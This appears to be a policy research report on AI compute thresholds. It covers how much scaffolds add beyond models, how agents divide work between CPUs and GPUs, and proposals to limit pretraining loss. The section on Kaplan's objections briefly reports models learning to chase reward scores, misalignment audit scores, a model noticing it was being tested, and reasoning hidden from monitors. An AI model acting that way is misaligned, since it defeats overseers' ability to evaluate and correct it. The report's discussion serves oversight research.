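Changing the model while keeping the rest of the setup similar has had clearer effects. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot on a single task, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

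The Remote Labor Index allows a similar comparison across many kinds of work. In the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 results, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of projects to a professional standard and Fable 5 completed 15.8%. Both ran in Claude Code with the same added tool for operating a desktop computer. A critic agent reviewed each model's work and sent it back for revision until the critic approved it or the budget ran out.

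However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while Opus 4.8 had only $50. The extra money probably explains little of the difference, because Fable 5's tokens cost more and the Center set the limits so that few projects would reach them. The improvement over earlier models is harder to attribute. Opus 4.6 had scored 4.17%, but the Center then changed the model, scaffold and budget and added the critic, all at the same time. It found that the critic improved results, but gives no score for the same model without it.

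Four months later the scores were much higher. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 ran at high effort, a setting that makes the model reason for longer. It is safer to treat the 20-point gap as a difference between two complete setups than between two models, because Opus 5.5 may not have had the same effort setting, scaffold and budget.

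Models run at the same settings can still use different amounts of inference. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor, as O’Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. At the exchange rate between tokens and training compute from GPQA Diamond, four times the tokens would have about the same effect as three times the training compute. Some of a model's apparent advantage may therefore come from extra inference, although the model also has to be good enough to use the extra tokens well.

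The index also rates Fable 5.2 more favorably than other tests do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles it out as a large gain, but writes that some benchmarks show minimal improvement over Opus 5.5 and that Opus 5.5 still leads on a few. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model for vetted users, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for an employee in tests on Epoch AI's own everyday work.

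Models matter more than scaffolds, but this only partly supports compute thresholds. Nesov guessed that Fable and Opus 5.5 were probably both trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, California's threshold puts them in the same class despite the gap in their index scores.

### Do scaffold gains fade or grow?

One view is that scaffolds matter less as models improve, because models learn to do what the scaffolds did for them. Step-by-step prompting is an example, and the rule about 45% success supports the same view for teams. The opposite view is that better models can use more complicated systems. Davidson and colleagues noted that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough. Goemans and colleagues combine these views, arguing that returns diminish for basic tools and prompts but can increase for complex systems with many steps and tools.

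The retry example shows how both can be true. The table applies one retry, with a perfect check and independent errors, to a weaker and a stronger model:

| Steps in task | Success per step | Without retries | With one retry | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 95% | 59 |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 18 |
| 200 | 95% | Under 0.01% | 61% | 61 |
| 200 | 99% | 13% | 98% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 95% | Under 0.01% | 8% | 8 |
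| 1,000 | 99% | Under 0.01% | 90% | 90 |

The scaffold helps the stronger model less on the short task, because that model had little room to improve. On the longest task, the same scaffold makes the stronger model reliable but barely helps the weaker one. As models improve, the gains from scaffolds may therefore shrink on any particular benchmark but grow on the longest tasks that agents can attempt.

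The experiments don't settle whether this happens in practice. Yang and Shi warn that the usual way of looking for a decline is biased, because when a single agent scores badly by chance, the team's gain over it looks large. When they avoided this by measuring each model's ability on separate tasks, they found a slope of −0.41, with a confidence interval from −1.51 to +0.68, which is compatible with either a steep decline or a rise. The AI Security Institute's finding that newer models gain more from large token budgets supports growing returns, but it concerns inference rather than scaffold design.

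Goemans and colleagues concede that many of their best-known examples, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the model is important. But they argue that scaffolds also raise the minimum ability available to everyone, so more people can do something dangerous even if the most capable systems still need the best models. This matters much more for a threshold meant to catch every dangerous model than for one that only has to rank models.

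### Frontier results from models below 10^25

Some models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP have matched leading ones, mostly on problems with short answers. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. DeepSeek developed V3.2 from the same base model as R1, so its total training compute is probably below 10^25 FLOP too.

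Scaffolds contributed little to either result. DeepSeek trained both models to reason at length, so the gains came from reinforcement learning and extra inference. The strongest evidence for orchestration still comes from Qwen3-4B, which matched larger models in mathematics by combining its own solutions.

For long tasks with tools, however, none of the experiments above ran a direct test, which would put a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP on the Remote Labor Index with the same scaffold and token budget as a frontier model. Caparelli Piochi describes a hypothetical cybersecurity agent whose base model is below the threshold but which becomes dangerous once it has tools and a large inference budget.

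As with repeated sampling, the compute needed is too small to be the obstacle. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so a run of 50 million tokens takes about 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of its training compute. Errors that retries can't fix are a more likely obstacle. In the 1,000-step example, a second retry would raise the weaker model's success rate from 8% to 88% if its errors were independent and the check perfect. But if one step in a hundred is beyond the model, its chance of completing all 1,000 stays below 0.01%, however many retries it gets.

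## Where does an agent's work run, and what does a GPU count miss?

An agent normally does nearly all its arithmetic on accelerators, even when it spends most of its time on tools that run on CPUs. The number of accelerators therefore still limits how many agents can run at once. But it is a poor guide to how capable those agents are, and a count can miss the people who use them, because anyone can rent a model that runs on somebody else's chips.

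### One task, two kinds of processor

Suppose a company's software stops working after an update to a library it depends on, and an agent has to find the cause and fix it. The work begins on a CPU, where the scaffold combines the request, the tool descriptions and any stored notes into a prompt, splits the text into tokens and sends them to a GPU.

The GPU works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt together and stores the intermediate results in its memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. In decode, it writes the reply one token at a time. According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), computing speed limits prefill, while memory limits decode. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

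The model's reply is only text, such as a request to search the company's documentation for the library's name. A CPU parses the request, checks that the agent is allowed to make it, runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The GPU then processes the new text and generates another request. The agent might go on to open the library's release notes in a browser, edit a file and run the test suite, all on CPUs, with another model call after each step. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the software that coordinates them also runs on a CPU, but the second agent's model calls go to a GPU.

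Researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin counted 580 model calls and 552 tool calls in a single workload, according to Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (2026). *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that agents' CPUs were idle more than 80% of the time overall, but less than 20% during tool calls. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares several agent frameworks, also found that heavy CPU use is normal once a tool call starts. A GPU can spend less time idle because it can serve other agents while one agent's tests run.

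### Where the time goes

Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, timed five agents on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other had a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU and a faster GPU, the H200.

| Agent and task | Step timed | Share of time, RTX Pro 6000 machine | Share of time, H200 machine |
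|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack: questions about documents | Retrieval on the CPU | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| ChemCrow: large molecules | Calculating molecular shapes on the CPU | 85% | 88% |
| ChemCrow: medium molecules | Model inference | 58% | 53% |
| LangChain: questions about web pages | Summarising pages on the CPU | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| SWE-Agent: programming | Running code on the CPU | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
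| Toolformer: mathematics | Model inference | 88% | 77% |

Some of the high CPU shares come from choices in the experiment. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so inference was quick. The web agent summarised pages with an older statistical program that runs on a CPU, although a language model could have done this on a GPU. The document agent compared each question with every stored passage, which is much slower than the approximate search that many products use. Two of the five researchers work at Intel, which sells CPUs.

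*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), which also has an Intel co-author, found the opposite pattern. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran Claude Code with open models of 27 and 31 billion parameters on two H100 chips. Across five benchmarks, the model took 71% to 98% of the time and tools took 2% to 29%. The tool share was highest on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks that requires a lot of web searching.

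Even 29% overstates the work done on CPUs, because when an agent launched a second agent, the study counted the second agent's whole running time as a tool call, including its model calls. On GAIA, such calls averaged between 5 and 15 minutes. Using total tool time to estimate CPU time therefore gives too high a figure.

A tool can also spend its time waiting for somebody else's computer. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, separated these waits from local work:

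| Task | Largest part of the time | Share spent on local tools | Average CPU use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from stored documents | Local retrieval | 62% | 86% of one core |
| Web search | Waiting for web services (49%) | 10.5% | 14% of one core |
| Programming | Waiting for the model | 39% | 22% of one core |

The web search agent was among the slowest and used the least CPU. The model accounted for less than half of its running time, and the agent spent most of the rest waiting for replies over the internet, so its time outside the model is a poor measure of how much work CPUs did.

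### Why the bottleneck moves

The widest survey, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), covers tests of ten applications, with about 65,000 model calls and 118,000 tool calls. In five of the ten, tools and other components outside the language model took about as much time as the model or more. An agent that operated a desktop computer spent over 70% of its time on the desktop itself, and one that did machine-learning research spent 90% running its experiments.

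They then changed one thing at a time, and the main source of delay moved:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code gets a different kind of request | Model takes up to 90% of the time (for example, database questions) | Tools take up to 84% (for example, map questions) |
| A web agent gets three views of each page instead of one | Model takes 47% | Model takes 62% |
| A research agent uses a larger model to write and summarise | Model takes 38% | Model takes 49% |
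| A desktop agent's model serves four requests at once instead of one | Desktop is the bottleneck | Model is the bottleneck |
| A document agent's parts move to separate machines, with ten requests at once | Database takes 47% | Network takes 67.5% |

Adding CPU cores can also make an agent's work much faster, but only on some tasks. Choi and colleagues found that going from two cores to eight made document retrieval 13 times faster but web search only 4% faster. Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* that a single agent working at a command line hardly benefits either. Going from one core to four cut the typical time for the CPU's part of a task by 3% to 5%, and going to eight brought no clear further gain.

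The Azure and Texas researchers, who had production data as well as experiments, also found that either processor could briefly become the bottleneck. Network World quotes an outside analyst, Sanchit Vir Gogia, as saying that tools took at least as long as inference in more than 27% of requests, which would mean inference took longer in nearly three quarters of them. Gogia said the GPU remains indispensable but no longer accounts for all the time a request takes.

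### Time is not arithmetic

The time shares in these studies don't show that rules based on accelerators or FLOP measure the wrong processor. When Raj and colleagues moved the programming agent to the machine with the faster GPU, the share of time spent running code rose from at most 38% to as much as 65%. A faster GPU writes the same tokens sooner, so the CPU's share of the time goes up even though the GPU does just as much computation.

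The operations themselves are easy to estimate. Take an agent whose model has 100 billion active parameters and writes 10,000 tokens. With the 2N rule, that costs

10,000 × 2 × (100 × 10^9) = 2 × 10^15 FLOP

Suppose its tools also keep eight CPU cores busy for a full minute, at 5 × 10^10 FLOP per second each:

8 × (5 × 10^10) × 60 ≈ 2 × 10^13 FLOP

The CPUs do about 1% of the arithmetic. If the model writes 100 tokens per second, the CPUs account for 60 of the 160 seconds, or 38% of the time. They would have to run for 83 minutes to do as many operations as the model does.

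This calculation overstates the CPUs' arithmetic, because searching files or installing software involves few floating-point operations. Choi and colleagues' measurements suggest a much lower figure for ordinary programming. Their slowest coding benchmark took 95 seconds per request on average. At 22% of one core, that is about 21 seconds of work by a single core, or 10^12 FLOP at the same speed. A model with 100 billion active parameters does that much arithmetic to write five tokens.

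Retrieval shows even more clearly how a step can be slow without much arithmetic. Raj and colleagues searched a collection of 115 gigabytes. Suppose the stored numbers to be compared with each question took up the same space, at four bytes per number. There would be about 29 billion numbers, each needing one multiplication and one addition:

2 × (29 × 10^9) ≈ 6 × 10^10 FLOP

An 8-billion-parameter model uses that many operations to write about four tokens. The search is slow because the CPU has to read all those numbers from memory.

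The 1% figure depends on the model. A model with 4 billion active parameters would need only 8 × 10^13 FLOP for the 10,000 tokens, and the same minute of CPU work would be about 23% of the total. When a small model runs in a scaffold with compute-intensive tools, counting only the model's operations can leave out a noticeable part of the arithmetic.

Tools that run on GPUs can also use far more operations than the model. Chang and colleagues' machine-learning research agent ran its experiments in GPU-equipped containers, which accounted for over 99% of the estimated cost of a request. At the speed Meta reached when it trained Llama 3, an H100 performs 2 × 10^15 operations in five seconds, so an hour-long experiment on one chip would use about 700 times as many operations as the model needs for the 10,000 tokens. But a count of accelerators would include that chip, whether it runs the model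 or a tool.

The same reasoning applies to training. In reinforcement learning, an agent may run thousands of test suites on CPUs, and the EU and California rules don't make clear whether a developer must count those operations in the training total. For a large model, counting them would usually raise the contribution from reinforcement learning by around 1%, well within the 30% error the European Commission tolerates.

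CPUs use a lot of electricity relative to the arithmetic they perform. On the H200 machine, they accounted for 61% of the energy used above idle in document retrieval and 10% to 33% in programming, depending on how many requests ran at once. Measuring electricity would therefore capture much of the tool work that a count of operations leaves out.

### Neither share measures capability

A tool can improve an agent's results a lot while using little time or computation, as a calculator does when it gets a sum right. In Raj and colleagues' tests, Toolformer spent 77% to 88% of its time on model inference, which left at most 23% for its calculator and everything else. Yet Davidson and colleagues had estimated that Toolformer's tools were worth more than a twentyfold increase in training compute on some tasks.

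The CPU's share can also drop sharply with little effect on the answers. For example, an approximate search could greatly reduce the document agent's retrieval time and still usually find nearly the same passages.

A lot of an agent's work contributes nothing. In one of Yuan and colleagues' set-ups, a Gemma model with its reasoning turned off made 2,757 attempts to edit files on a data-analysis benchmark, and 95.4% of them failed. It averaged 109 rounds per task, with a maximum of 786. With reasoning turned on, the same model averaged 18 rounds. Judged by operations or tool calls, the version without reasoning would have seemed more capable.

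To find out what a tool contributes, an evaluator has to run the agent on the same tasks with and without it. Profiling can't replace that experiment because it records how long the tool ran, not what the agent would have done without it.

### What an accelerator count still bounds

For a given model, the number of accelerators limits how many tokens it can produce per second, and so how many agents can work at the same time. Yuan and colleagues measured this on two H100s running the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, with agents working at a command line:

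| Agents at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Prompt text already in the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30.1 | 451 | 99% |
| 20 | 17.0 | 339 | 17% |
| 25 | 10.3 | 258 | 19% |

The totals are upper limits because they assume that every agent is writing at the same moment. Adding ten agents slowed the system because their KV caches no longer fit in the GPUs' memory, so the GPUs had to discard older results and recompute them at later steps. Chang and colleagues report that one Claude Code session with a large DeepSeek model can need up to 11 gigabytes of GPU memory for its cache. A chip with 96 gigabytes could hold at most eight caches of that size, even if the model took up no space.

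Now apply the 15-agent result to the 16,384 GPUs Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model:

(16,384 / 2) × 15 ≈ 123,000 agents

Each agent would write up to 30 tokens per second. The same chips would support fewer agents if the model were larger. A company with only these chips couldn't run ten million such agents at once at that speed, whatever scaffold it used. This limit matters for risks that depend on the number of agents, such as a developer assigning a huge workforce of agents to its own research.

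The number of agents that appear to be active can still be much larger. Chang and colleagues analysed 35,037 sessions from a day of use of a commercial coding agent. The median session was working for only 20% of its lifetime and waiting for the rest, for example for a person to approve a step. If every session behaved like the median one, hardware for 123,000 working agents could support about 600,000 open sessions.

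Software also changes how much work a given number of chips can do. On the H200 machine, Raj and colleagues processed 1,566 tokens per second with one request at a time and 29,138 with 256 requests together, because the chip could use each reading of the model's parameters for many requests. Doubling the requests to 512 added only 13%. The Azure and Texas researchers designed a system that moves idle agents out of GPU memory and brings them back before they are needed. It handled the same work with about a third fewer GPUs, Network World reports, so an operator that kept all its GPUs could run about 1.5 times as many agents.

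A chip count and a count of operations can also give quite different results for agents. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, agents read between 1.5 and 7.3 tokens of new text for every token they wrote. With 15 agents, the 2N rule therefore gives between 3 × 10^13 and 10^14 operations per second for each H100. Meta reached 4 × 10^14 in training. At these rates, the same chips would take at least four times as long to reach 10^25 operations running these agents as training a model, although providers with bigger servers and more customers can probably narrow that gap. An inference-compute threshold set at the same number as a training threshold would be much harder to reach with the same hardware.

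### Fleets that grow in different ways

The world's capacity to run agents is growing faster than its computing power. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Its *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that the agent-running capacity of all chips sold to date rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

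These figures aren't directly comparable, because one covers new sales and the other covers the total stock. But if sales grow by a steady 2.5-fold a year, the stock eventually grows at about the same rate. Suppose it did so in that year. Each unit of computing power could then run about

4.6 / 2.5 ≈ 1.8

times as many agents as a year earlier. Epoch AI attributes the faster growth largely to newer chips. This fits what the profiling studies found, since decode took 91% to 99% of the model's running time in Yuan and colleagues' tests, and decode depends more on memory than on arithmetic speed. A chip with faster memory can run more agents without performing more operations per second at its peak.

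A hardware threshold set in operations per second, like the one for clusters in Biden's revoked order, would therefore allow more agents every year, as would one set in H100-equivalents based only on arithmetic speed. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow, so the rough factor of 1.8 shouldn't be extrapolated far.

CPU demand is growing too. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) compares agents with human users on FASRC, a research cluster at Harvard. Agents were a small fraction of the users but submitted most of the jobs and used 29.1% of the CPU core-hours. Claude Code, which generated the most agent activity, came out only in 2025, so much of this demand must be recent.

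Jobs that agents started, such as scientific computations, used an even larger share of the cluster's GPU-hours, 42.7%. Products like Claude Code normally call a model on the provider's servers, so the university's figures wouldn't include those calls.

Some operators now have very large numbers of CPUs per GPU. Adiletta and colleagues describe SwarmX, a scheduling system that its developers tested on production infrastructure with nearly a million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs, or about 1,000 cores per GPU. Meta's Llama 3 servers had two CPUs for eight GPUs. If each CPU had 64 cores, like the Intel chip Raj and colleagues used, that would be 16 cores per GPU, about a sixtieth of the SwarmX ratio. Other companies may not need as many CPUs per GPU as the SwarmX infrastructure had, because the need depends so much on the tools agents use.

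For simple tools, 16 cores per GPU might be plenty. Adiletta and colleagues ran the CPU side of eight command-line agents on the eight main cores of one desktop processor, using recorded model replies and simulated GPU delays. The typical task needed about 20% more CPU-side time than it did when one agent ran alone on one core. The example with 16,384 GPUs has about two cores for each of its 123,000 agents, so the CPUs already in the servers could probably run the agents' tools.

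The rise in CPU demand confirms that agents do a lot of work outside the model, on machines that a GPU count misses. But CPUs would be a poor basis for a threshold, because they also run nearly all other software, a desktop CPU is enough for several agents, and extra cores often don't change what an agent achieves.

### Running agents without owning accelerators

A company can build a large agent service using only ordinary CPU servers. Choi and colleagues did this on a small scale, running all the tools on a rented Microsoft machine with 24 virtual CPUs while Google's Gemini 3 Flash supplied the model replies over the internet. They left GPU use out of their analysis because it was "not visible" to them as customers.

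Their results give an idea of how far one such machine goes. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, its CPU reached its limit at two new requests per second. If each request takes 95 seconds, then one request per second keeps about

1 × 95 = 95 agents

at work at any time. A thousand of these machines could support the tools of 95,000 agents, provided that the model provider sold enough tokens. Choi and colleagues replayed recorded replies when they tested many requests together, so they didn't check that last condition.

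A complete count of the world's chips would include the accelerators, but a count by owner assigns them to the model provider or its cloud company. The provider's customer could run 95,000 agents and report zero accelerators. A cloud company with a million GPUs may also run very few agents of its own.

Export controls on chips have the same weakness, since they don't by themselves prevent a company from renting a model that runs on chips in another country. The provider could cut that company off, and the provider's chips limit how many agents its customers can run in total. Within that limit, one customer can go from running ten agents to ten thousand overnight without anyone buying or moving a chip.

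## Can capability be measured directly?

Evaluators can measure a model's capability directly, but only after training. Pretraining loss is available earliest, but it doesn't reflect tools, retries or teams of agents. Capabilities indexes and time horizons do, but only for the scaffold and budget the tester chose. Plotting scores against budget shows the effect of those choices, but costs much more.

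### OpenAI's case for pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and set common limits. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

To compute the loss, a developer shows the model text it has never seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over n tokens, the loss is

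L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Perplexity is e^L. OpenAI's figure for L is 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If these are natural logarithms per token, the perplexities are about 2.5 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.5 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

机器之心 reports that Pachocki's reasons include that loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, that it doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do, and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Loss also has an advantage over a count of operations, because a developer who finds a way to train the same model with a sixth of the compute gets the same loss. A limit on loss would therefore still apply to efficient models like the Claude models Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

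OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, all measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to them. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for this factor as 4 to 10.

This may not be a lasting change. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated improvements at once. This fits what Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anthropic's figures also partly support gw's argument. Its loss fell by 0.063 in the 37 months to April 2026 and, if its unreleased models count, by another 0.025 in the next seven months, which is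 about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

### Comparing loss between companies

Companies calculate these numbers on different text and in different units. One cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.9 per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.1. The second looks worse per token, but its total loss is lower (220 against 225), so it predicted the text better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters corrects for the difference in tokenizers.

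Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on a lot of code will predict OpenAI's codebase well even if it isn't better at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did not use loss on a fixed text to compare training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They used benchmark scores instead, and found that better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. If that also holds for much larger models (theirs used at most 10^19 FLOP), the main source of progress in pretraining is better data, which also makes loss hard to compare.

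The problem may be smaller in practice. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of open models on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all newer than the models' training data. The three results correlated strongly, so a neutral organisation could probably build a shared test text. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also believes this.

### Kaplan's three objections

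Two weeks after Pachocki's proposal, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and argued against using loss alone as a limit. The first objection is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. The table lists the loss figures beside scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Losses can be compared only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
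|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model (August 2026) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

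A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Among recent models, a limit at 0.240 would have stopped Anthropic's August model and allowed Opus 5.5, which scores slightly higher. Over longer periods the two columns move together, so loss still helps distinguish one generation of models from another.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. 机器之心 lists several ways, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Developers have less reason to make a model score badly on a broad set of benchmarks, because they would have to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

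The third objection, about safety, is that companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together, the ones with stronger pretraining behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts, because Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at noticing that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it.

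### How much a limit on loss would still do

Ivanov's study puts a rough number on the first objection. It used 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and its release date. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so

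6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

of the progress would have continued without any improvement in pretraining. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result transfers to closed models at all. It might not, since some open-weight developers train on the answers of closed models, and a limit would presumably slow those models too. The 6.9 points also combine better post-training with longer reasoning, so they can't tell us how much either contributed.

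The AI Futures Project still supports a limit on pre-training perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that companies could game it. In their example, a model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss is infinite, but it can still be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to catch anything so crude, but admit that it may be unclear whether an unusual training objective counts as gaming.

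Larsen and colleagues worry more about overhang, in which companies under a limit keep finding better training methods without using them and could catch up quickly if the limit ended or somebody broke it. They would therefore prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still consider Pachocki's limit better than nothing if a reasonable third party enforces it.

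A model's loss can't be used to detect what orchestration adds, because it measures how well the model predicts a fixed text without tools. It is the same whether the model later answers one question or runs as fifty copies with a browser and a debugger.

### Many benchmarks, one score

A capabilities index starts from finished models and their test results. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D determine the score:

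score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Models don't need to have taken the same tests, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of reference notes, explains. Two models with no test in common can be compared through a third that took tests with both.

The scaffold and the reasoning effort affect an index through the benchmark scores. If a model gets 50% on a benchmark with a = 1 and a better scaffold raises the score to 73%, the benchmark now implies a value of C one unit higher, as if the model itself had improved, because the formula has no term for the scaffold. An index therefore reflects gains from orchestration only on benchmarks where the tester used the better scaffold, and it counts them as improvements in the model.

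Test conditions can also change the measured trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, which allows five attempts at writing working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. The restricted test is the wrong one for judging agents, but it may be the better guide to what the models can do without help.

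According to a companion page of notes, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones or recomputed by outsiders.

Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. The realistic maximum is about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. In the formula, with a = 1, a model four units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2% and one five units above scores 99.3%. A whole unit of capability then changes the score by only about one percentage point, which a few faulty questions can hide. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests, and *We're actually running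 out of benchmarks*, a post on LessWrong, describes how quickly models have been saturating them.

Capability scores are uncertain even when the tests are good. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. It estimates that the frontier advances 16.6 points a year, so the interval covers about five months of progress. If a legal threshold were set at 155, it would be unclear whether the model was above or below it.

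The units are a matter of convention too. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This matters little for a threshold, which only needs models to be in the right order, but it matters a lot for rules about speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on whether overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. A different but equally reasonable scale could change whether that threshold is met.

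### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

A time horizon has more natural units. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A curve of roughly this form relates a model's success to the time t that a person needs:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The choice of 50% matters because, with b = 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks shorter than seven hours. The AI Security Institute's horizons for hacking use the 80% standard, so they aren't interchangeable with METR's.

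Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Models do less well on tasks where no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours of mixed work.

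Longer tasks are becoming very expensive to calibrate. Suppose METR wanted 30 tasks that take a person 100 hours, with three people doing each one:

30 × 3 × 100 = 9,000 hours

That is over four years of full-time work, split among experts in the right field. If horizons continue to double every 3.6 months, they will go from 27 to 100 hours in about seven months. Models would already be completing half of these tasks by then. METR could use estimates instead of measured times, but the horizon would then be only as accurate as the estimates. People are also a less useful standard than they were, because models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

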